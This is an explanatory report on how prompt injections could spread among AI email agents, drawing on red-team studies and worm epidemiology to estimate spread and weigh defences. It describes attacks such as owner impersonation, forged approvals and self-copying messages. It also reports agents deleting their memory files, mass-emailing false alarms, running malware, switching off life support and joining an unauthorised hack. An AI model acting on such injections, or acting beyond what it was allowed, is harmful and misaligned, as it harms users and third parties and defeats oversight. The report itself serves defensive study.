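Displayed names are the weakest of these grounds, because on many services people can change their own. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when researchers tried this on working agents. The team set up six OpenClaw agents, each with its own virtual machine, files, email account and access to the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, and many tried to make them misbehave.

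One researcher kept asking an agent called Ash for private information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed, because a Discord account's ID stays the same when its name changes. But when the researcher opened a new private channel as "Chris", Ash accepted the name. It then deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and let the researcher take over administrative access.

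Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation from the new channel, so it judged the sender's identity mainly by name and tone. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's fixed ID into the agent's standing instructions. That would probably have stopped this impostor, but an agent that also uses email and other services needs an equally reliable way to identify its owner on each of them.

After the two weeks ended, a researcher again posed as Chris, told Ash about an invented emergency involving a dangerous person, and asked it to warn all its email contacts and get other agents to post about it on Moltbook. Ash emailed its whole contact list and tried to post on Moltbook too, but its account was already suspended. Within minutes, several people in the study were asking about the message.

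This came closer to a complete hop than Morris II or ZombieAgent did. Ash acted on a false message, took the recipients from its own contacts and sent the email from its own account. But a person had to type the order into a chat, and Shapira and colleagues don't describe a second agent passing the warning on.

Other attempts failed. One agent refused to publish a fake system notice designed to make other agents send out data and spread a false alarm. It also refused a disguised version. Another agent refused to send an email with a forged sender address, as the Klez worm usually did.

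### What the cases can't show about frequency

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, and they say they did not try to estimate how often. They did not document every failed attempt. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so this case could suggest that the agents resist impersonation well or poorly, depending on how many attempts failed. The agents also had far more freedom than a cautious company would allow, including unrestricted use of their machines' command lines.

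Repeated tests can estimate how often an agent fails. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt reported incidents as 108 tests and ran each one on five current models, normally three times per model. Most tests had a control version that kept the task but removed the hazard. The results supported 32 of the incidents and gave weaker support to 23, while 51 did not recur and two had no control. With so few runs, the true rate of harm in those 51 could still be as high as 11% to 20%, so the lack of failures is poor evidence that the agents can't be fooled.

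### A verified account proves less than it seems to

Mail systems can confirm that a message came from Harold's account, but not whether Harold, his misled assistant or an intruder sent it. A digital signature has the same limit. *PCM* (2026), a proposal for signed messages between agents, points out that an agent can sign a false statement with its own valid key. If the next agent accepts the statement, later agents may build on it without checking it again.

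A signature can even make a false claim more persuasive. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, showed models claims that actions such as paying a $100 expense had been approved. The models could not see the official record, which sometimes contradicted the claim. In one experiment with 24 tasks, when the claim was false, a signed approval from someone with delegated authority made Claude Sonnet 5 choose the action 33 to 42 percentage points more often. The increase was similar when the claim was true. The model saw the same text in both cases, so it could not tell true claims from false ones.

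The effect varies between models. When the researchers showed the models a verified identity but no delegated authority, Claude chose the action in none of the false cases and Llama 4 Maverick chose it in 98.3% of them. Each model's rate was the same when the claim was unsigned.

### Do agents trust other agents too much?

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to get 18 models, dated between November 2024 and July 2025, to run malware on a test computer. Seventeen ran it at least once when a user asked directly, and 15 did when an agent came across the request in a document. All 18 did when one agent read the document and passed the request to a second agent.

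The study's best-known finding, that models which refuse a user will obey a fellow agent, is accurate but rests on very few models. Only one, a version of Llama 4, had refused the user every time, and only three had resisted the document. The percentages are the share of models that failed at least once in up to 18 attempts, so they don't measure how likely an attack is to work.

Trust in fellow agents may not fully explain the result either. The second agent's only job was to carry out what the first one sent. The request also reached it as a bare command. In the other two tests, the request was surrounded by manipulative text, which may have helped some models recognise the attack.

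More recent results suggest that what an agent's standing instructions say about a source matters a great deal. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put models in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat, then sent them messages arguing that keeping the crew alive was not their job. The messages were identical, but the standing instructions described their source differently. Grok 4.7 switched off life support in all six runs where the instructions presented the messages as its own assignment, and in none of the six where they came from a peer. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 16 of 16 runs with the trusted source, 10 of 20 with the peer and 4 of 17 with an untrusted source, while Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

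A message from a peer doesn't automatically override an agent's duties, though it did half the time with GPT-5.6 Luna. The samples are small, and Habdank notes that no failures in six runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39%.

The leading models now usually resist when a fellow agent openly pushes for something dangerous. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), a scripted teammate repeatedly pressed 18 models to take an unsafe shortcut. The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic resisted in 93% to 98% of tests, and seven freely downloadable models resisted in 56% to 94%. These figures probably overstate how well the models would resist a harmful message that looks like a routine request from Harold's assistant, because it would be harder to recognise.

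Agents may also join in with their peers without any impersonation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Wu and colleagues report that METR (2026), an evaluation group that investigated the incident, attributed the agents' participation partly to a general inclination to help their peers.

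Displayed names also affect how agents judge one another. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied agents that each coordinated four others, one of which had a risky goal. Labels showed the coordinator which of the four belonged to its own model family. When the researchers swapped these labels, the coordinator got the risky agent's answer nearly three times as often. Even when another agent contradicted that answer, the coordinators acted on it in 72% of cases on average. Of the three defences the team tried, hiding the labels helped most consistently. Better identity standards could prevent the swap, but a coordinator might still give too much weight to a correct label.

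Credentials also make agents more persuasive. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models went along with a mistaken majority of other agents 13.3% of the time, and 23.5% when the majority had a safety credential.

Trust between agents can also be useful. In the Discord study, a researcher asked two agents to move a file, and only one refused. When the two later talked, the one that had refused warned the other, which became more cautious. But harmful instructions could spread the same way. After a researcher planted such instructions in a set of rules that Ash followed, Ash shared the rules with another agent without being asked.

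### Can an agent know that it has permission?

An email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. It contains no hidden text or strange commands. Paying is right if the approval is real and wrong if the sender made it up, but the email reads the same either way. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) use this example in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* to argue that the usual account of prompt injection, as instructions hidden in data, is too narrow.

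Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that whether information should be passed on depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms the sender shares it. Medical details that a patient gives a doctor are fine in the clinic but not in an email to the patient's employer. They apply the same five questions to an agent's actions. The agent has to work out most of the answers from what it reads, and an attacker can lie about any of them.

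Their main experiment used an email assistant that could send mail, but its user had asked only for something like a summary of the inbox. The attack counted as successful if the assistant sent any email. Ordinary emails with a false claim of permission worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.67% of cases. The researchers then had a second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 write and revise emails for 150 scenarios, with up to 15 versions in each of three separate attempts, and it succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios. The best emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. In one example, Claude rejected the original claim because the sender offered no support for it, but mistook a later version for an instruction from its own user.

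The attacking model could read the assistant's standing instructions and got feedback after every failure, advantages that an outsider might lack. It often didn't need the feedback, though, because its first email worked 61.4% of the time. Sending one unwanted email is also a fairly minor failure, but it is the one that matters most for a message that spreads.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also offer a short proof. It compares two situations that look identical to the agent, one in which the refund is genuine and one in which an attacker invented the approval. Because the agent sees the same thing in both, it pays with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore pays the attacker with probability *p* and refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. For example, an agent that pays 30% of such refunds pays 30%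 of the fraudulent ones and refuses 70% of the honest ones.

The proof is sound but establishes less than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that two such situations exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this may not hold everywhere. If the agent can look up the approval in the finance department's records, it can tell the situations apart and the problem disappears. They also argue informally that attackers can always invent new contexts, while each method of checking covers only some of them. This seems right for a mailbox, where colleagues constantly refer to conversations that nobody recorded.

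### Limits that work when judgement fails

An agent doesn't have to judge every message correctly if other software stops it from acting on its mistakes. Zhu and colleagues tested this by giving four models invalid approvals in 48 tasks. Llama requested the action in 54.2% of trials, Nvidia's Nemotron in 52.1%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8% and Claude never. A fixed program then checked every approval and blocked all the requested actions, whichever model made them. The researchers had built the program to reject invalid approvals, so this result was certain in advance, which is the program's advantage over a model's judgement.

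Lupinacci and colleagues found some evidence that narrow tools help in a small test of three models. When the second agent could only use a tool for testing network connections, it did not run the malware that the first agent passed on. With a more flexible tool, all three models failed again. The narrow tool did not protect an agent that received the request from a user or a document, apparently because the tool did not check what the model gave it. A single-purpose tool therefore limits an agent only if it can't be used for anything else.

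Instructions can set limits too, but less reliably. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, a colleague's email asked the agent to do one thing it had permission to do and one thing it didn't. GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised email in 65% of scenarios and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the user stated that outside mail needed approval, GPT-5.4 never sent it, but GPT-5.2 still sent it 12% of the time. A mail server that held back unapproved outside mail would have stopped the emails from both models.

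This is a strong reply to the claim that prompt injection is unavoidable, because an injection that can't cause a harmful action does little damage. But somebody still has to decide which approvals count. If an attacker controls the account of a manager who may approve payments, Zhu and colleagues' program will accept a false approval from that account. Requiring two managers to approve would force the attacker to control two accounts, but under a rule that required two approvals out of three, Claude requested the action in only 0.8% of the cases where it was justified.

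Limits also help less when the harmful action looks like ordinary work. Requiring a person to approve posts to the all-staff list would keep Harold's misled assistant from reaching 400 people at once. But the assistant could still answer the caterer, which is part of its job, and a harmful message can spread through such replies alone. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept much of this. They recommend having software check claims against reliable records where it can, and training models to judge the rest better.

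### How people cope with a colleague's hijacked account

People have the same difficulty with mail from a hijacked account, because the name and address are both genuine. Very few recipients of the 2018 lateral phishing emails are known to have lost their accounts, but *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) cites phishing simulations that fooled about 9% to 20% of people.

Some agents do much worse than that. *AgentPhishing* (2026) tested nine email agents with phishing adapted to agents, and four of them complied with more than 45% of the malicious requests. The human and agent figures come from different attacks, so they don't show that agents are several times as gullible as people. The study also found that agents can handle older phishing emails safely, which suggests that an agent's good record against familiar phishing is a poor guide to how it would respond to a message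 written for it.

Pressure affects both people and agents. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) lists workload, time pressure and workplace norms among the things that make people susceptible. Agents don't get tired, but a researcher in the Discord study who cited a deadline got the agent Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher.

Memory helps people spot impostors. Someone who had just caught a stranger posing as Chris would be suspicious of a second Chris in another chat, but Ash began that chat with no memory of the first. Agents do benefit from a history with a sender. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents requests that went beyond what the user had allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of them with no previous contact, but 7.0% after the same sender had made some legitimate requests. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. A history doesn't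 guarantee safety, however, because an attacker could use the early messages to make unusual requests seem normal.

People and agents also both make the mistake of checking a message by asking the account that may be compromised, as some recipients of lateral phishing did. In the Discord study, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected this claim, but they confirmed their view by asking the owner on Discord, where an impostor would have given the same answer. They also treated each other's agreement as further evidence, although both relied on the same Discord account.

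Janet could phone Harold or walk over to his desk to check that he sent the message. Her assistant can do a similar check only if somebody has given it another way to reach a person, and Shapira and colleagues found that agents often have no trusted contact outside the services that an attacker might control.

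## How far and how fast could such a message travel?

A harmful message keeps spreading only if each victim produces, on average, more than one new victim. That average is the reproduction number, R. In experiments, such messages have passed along chains of up to ten agents, and one team measured an R of 1.3 to 2.1 early in its simulated outbreaks. Nobody seems to have measured R among real people's mailboxes, so estimating it for an actual office requires multiplying several uncertain numbers.

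### Four numbers multiplied together

For AI agents that read and send mail, a simple formula is:

R = n × a × p × s

- *n* is the number of people each victim's agent writes to.
- *a* is the share of those recipients whose own agents read the message.
- *p* is the chance that an agent which reads the message complies with it.
- *s* is the chance that an agent which complies can send mail without a person's approval.

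The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose Harold's misled assistant writes to 20 people. Agents read the mail of 30% of them, 10% of those agents comply, and half of those that comply can send without approval. R is then 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.3. Each generation of victims averages 30% of the size of the one before, so the average outbreak dies out after reaching 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + ... = 1 / (1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 victims, including Harold's assistant.

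The message would spread instead of dying out if the agents were easier to mislead. AgentWorm, the experiment on self-hosted OpenClaw agents by Zhang and colleagues, had an overall success rate of 63%. With that figure as *p*, R rises to 1.9. The tenth generation alone would then have about 580 victims, provided the message kept reaching new people. If each agent could write to only five people, R would fall to 0.47 and the message would die out again.

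| Illustrative case | n | a | p | s | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that usually resist | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Agents that usually comply | 20 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| The same agents, with five recipients each | 5 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

The limit of five people has to apply to the whole time an agent is affected. An agent that writes to five new people every day for a week reaches 35, which brings R back above one.

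R is also only an average. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, modeled a worm's spread as a branching process, in which each victim infects a random number of others. In a model like that, an outbreak with an R of 1.9 dies out by luck about one time in five, because the first few victims may happen to write only to people whose agents don't comply. Such luck can't stop an attacker who starts with many victims.

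For comparison, R was only about 0.15 for the hijacked work accounts that Ho and colleagues studied.

### Why 63% can't simply go into the formula

Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials on a private test network, 450 with each of five models. In each trial, an affected OpenClaw agent tried to pass a harmful message to a new one. A trial counted as a success only if the new agent stored the message, carried out its harmful action after a restart, and then passed the message on during an unrelated routine task. The success rate ranged from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax M2.5.

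That measure doesn't match *p* very well. It includes whether the agent passed the message on, which overlaps with *s*. It also allowed up to three attempts, each with up to eight turns of conversation, whereas a single email gets only one attempt unless the sender's agent writes again. The average success rate on the first attempt was about 46%, which would give an R of 1.4 in the example above.

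In another respect, 63% understates spread, because it excludes agents that failed to carry out the harmful action but still passed the message on. Across the five models, the new agent passed the message on in about 73% of trials.

The test conditions probably matter more than either of these adjustments. The agents had their default settings, and the channels where they met carried few other messages. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread and lower success at each hop outside the laboratory, because real channels carry a constant flow of other messages, people may notice odd requests, and some owners tighten the settings. They also did not test any models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose leading models tend to resist better.

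Researchers also search for text that works before measuring how well it works. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of assistants whose users exchange files, needed between 109 and 4,002 test jobs per model to find a message that spread. For another model, Grok 4.6, the team stopped because of cost after 571 jobs, when the message was reaching a second assistant in only about a fifth of runs. A success rate obtained after such a search describes what a persistent attacker might achieve with one model, and is a poor guide to how well an average injected message would spread.

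The other two numbers, *a* and *s*, are even less certain. *a* depends on how many people let agents read their mail, and *s* on how many of those people let the agents send without asking. There seem to be no published measurements of either for ordinary workplaces. People who are comfortable letting an agent read all their mail are probably more likely than average to let it send without asking, so *s* should be estimated from people who already use such agents, not from the whole office.

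### Contact lists are uneven

The formula gives every victim the same number of contacts, which is a poor description of email. Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002), in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, gathered address books from a large university computer system. After leaving out people who hadn't read their mail for 90 days, they had 16,881 users. They found address books for only about a quarter of them. These listed an average of 12 other users, or 3.4 links per person across the whole network.

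Newman and colleagues assumed a worst case in which the virus sent itself to everyone in each infected user's address book and every recipient became infected. Even then, an outbreak could reach only about 54% of the users, because no chain of address books led to the rest. Links in such a network can run one way, since Janet may have Harold's address when Harold doesn't have hers. Only 23% of the links ran in both directions, though that was far more than would be expected by chance.

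A few people had very large address books and also tended to appear in many other people's, so the average number of contacts can be misleading. Suppose 95% of people have 10 contacts and 5% have 210, which averages 20. If all contacts are mutual, each well-connected person appears on 210 lists, so messages reach them disproportionately often. On average, a link then leads to someone with about 115 contacts. In the example where agents usually resist, this raises R from 0.3 to about 1.7, even though the agents are no more gullible.

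The same imbalance helps defenders. If those 5% were immune, nobody left in the example would have more than 10 contacts, and R would be at most 0.15. Newman and colleagues found a similar effect in the real data. When they removed users at random, the largest possible outbreak shrank slowly, but after they removed the 10% with the largest address books, almost nothing could spread.

Address books may understate the imbalance. In *Modeling and Simulation Study of the Propagation and Defense of Internet Email Worm*, Zou, Towsley and Gong objected that address books leave out mailing lists, where one address can reach thousands of people, and that most worms also searched other files for addresses. They looked at more than 800,000 Yahoo groups, which had from 4 to more than 100,000 members, and concluded that email contacts as a whole were probably just as uneven.

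A message to the 400 colleagues on Harold's all-staff list would produce an average of 400 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 6 new victims, even if their agents usually resist. But if those six agents posted to the same list, they would reach the same 400 people again.

Zou and colleagues simulated worms among 100,000 users with an average of eight contacts each. The worm spread fastest in the network where the number of contacts varied most from person to person, because it soon reached a few people with hundreds of contacts and then used their lists. Making the best-connected 5% of users immune removed 55.5% of the links in that network and slowed the worm considerably. In networks where people had similar numbers of contacts, the same measure removed less than 20% of the links and had little effect.

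This did not stop the worm. Nearly all the remaining users were still connected, and the simulated network broke into separate pieces only after about 29% of users were immune. In the university data, 10% was enough, perhaps because real address books had fewer links to begin with. The two studies lead to the same conclusion about which mailboxes a company should protect first, but to different estimates of how many would be enough.

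### Overlapping circles slow the spread

Harold's contacts mostly know one another. In the university data, two people linked to the same user were about ten times as likely to be linked to each other as they would have been in a random network. A message sent by one member of a close group therefore keeps reaching people who have already received it.

Zou and colleagues explain the effect with a grid in which everyone has four neighbours. Four scattered victims have 16 links to people the worm has not yet reached. If instead one victim infected three of its neighbours, the four have only 10 such links. A model that assumes the victims are scattered then overestimates the speed of spread at that moment by 60%. In simulations on three types of network, the worm consistently spread more slowly than formulas with this assumption predicted.

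R can fall sharply when some contacts have already received the message. In the case where agents usually comply, suppose that 12 of the second victim's 20 contacts have already received it. If none of those 12 reacts to another copy, only the other eight can become new victims, and R drops from 1.9 to about 0.8.

Some agents that ignore the first copy may still react to a later one, however. Zou and colleagues assumed that each user had a fixed chance of opening a worm attachment, so someone who received several copies was more likely to open one. With a 10% chance per copy, five copies give a 41% chance. Agents might behave like this too, and in the AgentWorm trials the attack succeeded against several models on a later attempt. But further attempts raised the attacker's success rate by only eight percentage points against GLM-5, one of the five models, so repeated copies won't affect every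 agent equally.

Which network matters also depends on how the message reaches new people, as SC Magazine's *IM security* notes of worms in general. Newman and colleagues studied address books, and thought records of sent messages were only indirectly relevant because most messages don't carry viruses. For an assistant that spreads a message by answering mail, those records are probably the better guide. *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks* examined a network built from such records and found highly connected addresses that made spread much easier. In networks with this structure, even a very low infection rate can be enough for lasting spread.

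### How far messages have travelled between agents

The first experiments on spread between agents, in 2024, used fairly artificial settings. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that a harmful prompt could copy itself among language models working together on a task, even when the models did not share all their messages. *Agent Smith*, also from 2024, used an image instead of text and simulated up to a million agents chatting in pairs. Both showed that such copying was possible, but their agents had little in common with an assistant that has a mailbox, files and a user.

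AgentWorm used real agent software. Besides the single-hop trials, Zhang and colleagues started 90 chains and let each run for up to five hops. How far a chain got depended on what the agents passed on. Chains averaged 4.8 hops when an affected agent recommended an add-on package that contained the harmful text, and 4.1 when it sent a link to a web page. In both cases the text stayed in a file, and every agent got the same version.

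When the agents wrote the text out themselves, chains reached only 3.0 hops on average, and each hop succeeded 74% of the time. The models reworded the message as they passed it on. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer, and the instructions became vaguer. These chains seem to have used MiniMax M2.5, the most compliant of the five models, so a more resistant model would probably have broken them sooner.

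Zhang and colleagues also projected how the message would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They multiplied the success rate by five contacts per round, which gives 4.2 new victims per affected agent each round for MiniMax M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi K2.5. At MiniMax M2.5's rate, the message would reach most of the agents within about eight rounds. At Kimi K2.5's rate, it would take longer but still affect about 95% of them. The projection assumes that every contact's agent reads the message. It also assumes that any agent is equally likely to meet any other, which Zou and colleagues found exaggerates speed.

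If only 30% of contacts had an agent reading their messages, the figure for Kimi K2.5 would be 0.6 per round, too low to sustain the spread if each victim sent the message only once. But in the AgentWorm tests the harmful text survived all five restarts, so an affected agent could keep sending it for many rounds. Whether this adds many victims depends on how often the agent messages someone new.

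Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested three open-source agent frameworks in May 2026, withholding their names while the developers worked on fixes. The agents had separate workspaces and met in channels on services such as Slack and Telegram. In each framework, a single message from a test account affected a chain of three agents without further human action. Another chain of three crossed from one framework to another.

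Those results show that different agent products can pass on the same message, which matters because Harold's company and the caterer's are unlikely to use identical software. They are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen. Zha and Wang report 100% compliance for the two models they tested, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they don't give the number of trials, and both models are now old. They also write that a whole group of agents could be compromised within minutes, but they infer this from how often such agents check for work and give no measured times.

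In the AgentWorm study, differences between products made the message less effective. On another framework, Hermes Agent, the security scanner blocked the original version every time. The researchers adapted the message, but one spreading on its own would have no researcher to do this. The adapted version succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the equivalent test on OpenClaw.

### Longer chains, and the first measured R

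*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, reports the longest chains of transmission. In each session, an affected agent could exchange messages with a new one. The agents then lost their memory of the conversation and kept only what they had written to files. Some messages were still spreading after ten sessions.

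In the tests of messages that called for a specific action, the message spread in about half of the meetings between an affected agent and another agent. According to the study, a message tends to spread through a group if each affected agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the chance that the message spreads in one meeting. With a *p* of one half, that means more than two others. In roughly half of the failures, the affected agent never sent the message. Unlike the Klez worm, agents with leftover work often got distracted by it and forgot the message.

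Susceptibility varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in these tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The setting also mattered. When Papadopoulos and colleagues moved the experiment to a simulated social network, their usual methods failed to produce a message that spread. The agents trusted strangers' posts less, and a harmful post had to compete with unrelated ones. The researchers also found attempts to spread harmful messages on the real agent network Moltbook, but none that were very successful.

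A busy mailbox has some of that competition for attention, but its messages come from people the user knows. How well messages spread there probably falls between the private meetings, where they spread well, and the social network, where they mostly did not.

Only *Share-Borne AI Virus* measured R directly. Its assistants never contacted one another, but they read and wrote files that their users shared. Harmful text in one file could enter an assistant's memory and from there the next file. In three simulated groups of 30 assistants, each assistant affected early on led to 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the run. R then fell below one as fewer unaffected assistants remained. By the end, the message had reached 60% to 80% of the assistants that used GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those that used either of two models that were more susceptible.

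In these experiments, a server outside the assistants restored the harmful text to its original form at each hop, so rewording could not weaken it. The researchers also designed the groups so that outbreaks would not die out or reach everybody too easily. An R above one was partly a product of the experimental design, so it shouldn't be taken as a forecast of how a message would spread in an office.

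Without the server, the message spread much less. In tests on one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, it reached at least one assistant in 38% of runs, made a second hop in 30%, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%. The true decline is somewhat less steep, because the groups were small and some runs ended while the message was still spreading.

The study also suggests that the spread in these groups depended more on which files the assistants read than on how easily they were misled. An assistant that read an affected file took up the harmful text between 69% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of the files that unaffected assistants read contained it. The number of affected assistants grew steadily, by one every two time steps, whereas a simple model with an R above one predicts faster and faster growth.

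A few assistants did most of the spreading, as expected from the email studies. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that 53% of affected assistants passed the text to no one, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the spread. In one run, one file accounted for 22 of the 30 victims and was still affecting new readers 41 time steps after it was created. An old email thread that people keep returning to could spread a message in the same way.

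### Text changes as it travels

Every copy of the Klez.H worm could do what the first one did, because computers copy program files exactly. A month after its release, the worm was still in about one of every 170 emails. A message that agents reword as they pass it on may not last that long, even if it spreads well at first.

Suppose R starts at 1.9 and rewording reduces it by a fifth at every hop, to 1.5, 1.2 and then just below one. The outbreak grows for three hops, shrinks from the fourth, and ends with about 18 victims on average. If R stayed at 1.9, the outbreak would keep growing until it ran out of people to reach. The AgentWorm chains are evidence for this kind of decline, although nobody has measured its size in email.

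Papadopoulos and colleagues found that some messages kept spreading at much the same rate even as agents reworded them and their content changed. One message began by promoting American dominance and ended up as a remark about the kind of computer the agents ran on, which no longer served the purpose of whoever started it. That is better for the recipients than an intact harmful message, though they would still have a nuisance to clear up.

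Email can also carry text forward without rewording it. Replies often quote the message they answer, as the agent's did in OpenAI's simulated example, and attachments and shared files preserve text too. The decline seen when agents write everything from scratch may therefore be much smaller in email, at least until someone deletes the quoted text.

### Agents don't wait until Monday

Klez usually could not spread until a person looked at the mail. Zou and colleagues included this delay in their simulations by giving each user a typical interval between mail checks. The simulated worms spread faster when those intervals were irregular, even if the average stayed the same. A few people who checked early could start several new generations of the worm before the others had looked at their mail.

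A message spreads faster when agents check for mail more often. With an R of 1.9, ten hops would take ten days if people read their mail once a day, and less than two hours if agents read it every ten minutes. The number of victims would be the same in both cases. When R is below one, faster checking only makes the outbreak end sooner.

Speed matters mostly because it leaves less time to respond. Google took about an hour to stop the fake Google Docs application in 2017. In an hour, a message with an R of 1.9 and ten minutes per hop would spread from one victim to about 95, which a company could still handle. If the attacker began with 1,000 victims, the total would be about 95,000. An outbreak that began on a Friday night could spread for much longer before anyone noticed.

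These times assume that no person is involved. If Janet's assistant needs her approval before sending, the message goes no further along that branch until she responds, however fast the other agents are. Approval therefore slows the spread even if she clicks "allow" without reading, although in that case it doesn't reduce R.

### When everyone uses the same model

Computers in 2002 differed in ways that affected Klez's spread, such as whether they had Microsoft's patch. Agents differ too, but most run on models from a few companies, so an average value of *p* is misleading.

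A message can spread within one office even when R, calculated from the average compliance rate across offices, is below 1. For example, everybody in one office might have an assistant that complies with a certain message 60% of the time, while everybody in another office of the same size has one that never complies. The average is 30%, which gives an R of 0.9 with 20 recipients and the other numbers as before. But because people write mostly to their own colleagues, R is close to 1.8 inside the first office, so the message spreads there but not in the second.

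If the two assistants were mixed evenly through both offices, the message would keep reaching agents that ignored it, and the figure of 0.9 would be about right. A company that gives everyone the same assistant loses this protection. It may still be better off if that assistant is resistant, since a *p* near zero stops the message no matter how many contacts people have.

Researchers have barely studied mixed groups of assistants. In the file-sharing study, every assistant in a given run used the same model. Zha and Wang sent a message across different frameworks, but their chain was too short to show how much variety would slow an outbreak. Companies also change their models often, so a *p* measured one month may be wrong for every user of the product the next.

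## Which defences interrupt the spread, and how well do they work?

Training has sharply reduced how often the newest models act on harmful messages. Controls outside the model can stop a message even after it has misled the agent, and two of them blocked every attack in small tests. But some of these controls interfere with ordinary mail, and few people seem to switch them on.

### Training models to resist

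OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, the attacking model that also found the self-copying injections. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the training as a contest between GPT-Red and a varied group of target models:

1. GPT-Red gets a scenario in which it controls one piece of text, such as the body of an email, and a harmful goal to pursue.
2. It writes an injection, observes how the target responds and tries again.
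3. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The target earns one for resisting the attack and completing its user's task.
4. Both sides learn from the results. As the targets improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. Rewarding the targets for completing their tasks matters because a model could otherwise stay safe by ignoring all its mail, which would make it useless. OpenAI found no loss in GPT-5.6's normal abilities. The burden falls mainly on OpenAI, which used as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest training runs of this kind.

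In a copy of an earlier public contest, the attacker GPT-Red misled GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Training against GPT-Red made GPT-5.6 Sol fail one-sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections as the company's best model from four months earlier.

In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model as its user. A harmful email is an indirect injection, because the agent reads it on someone else's behalf. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The sixfold improvement therefore doesn't show how much safer the model became at reading mail.

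Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, did better on indirect attacks, while GPT-6 Luna did slightly worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a success rate of 99.79% for the model's defences, up from 96.23%. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna. Both of Cross's figures come from the research blog CellCog's reading of OpenAI's October safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

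| Model | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.20% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 19% |

The last column assumes that each attack has the same chance of success, regardless of whether the others succeeded. It shows why a small failure rate still matters for a mailbox that accepts mail from anyone. An attacker who sent 10,000 messages to different mailboxes would mislead about 287 agents at GPT-6 Sol's rate and 21 at Astra's. These rates come from attacks by a specialised model, so a clumsy injection would probably succeed less often.

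### One message in thirty, or one time in thirty?

How a failure rate of about 3% affects spread depends on whether the failures are spread evenly across injections or concentrated in a few. If every injection works 3% of the time, the reproduction number in the earlier example, where each victim's agent writes to 20 people, would be 0.09, and the message would die out almost immediately. If instead 3% of injections work nearly every time and the rest never do, a message that had already misled one agent would probably be one of that 3%, and the next agent with the same model would comply too. The reproduction number for that message would be close to 3.

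Published averages don't distinguish the two cases. The truth probably lies between them. But the emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian refined against one model often worked unchanged on others, which is a bad sign. For a spreading message, the most useful figure would be how often an injection that has worked once works again on a fresh copy of the agent.

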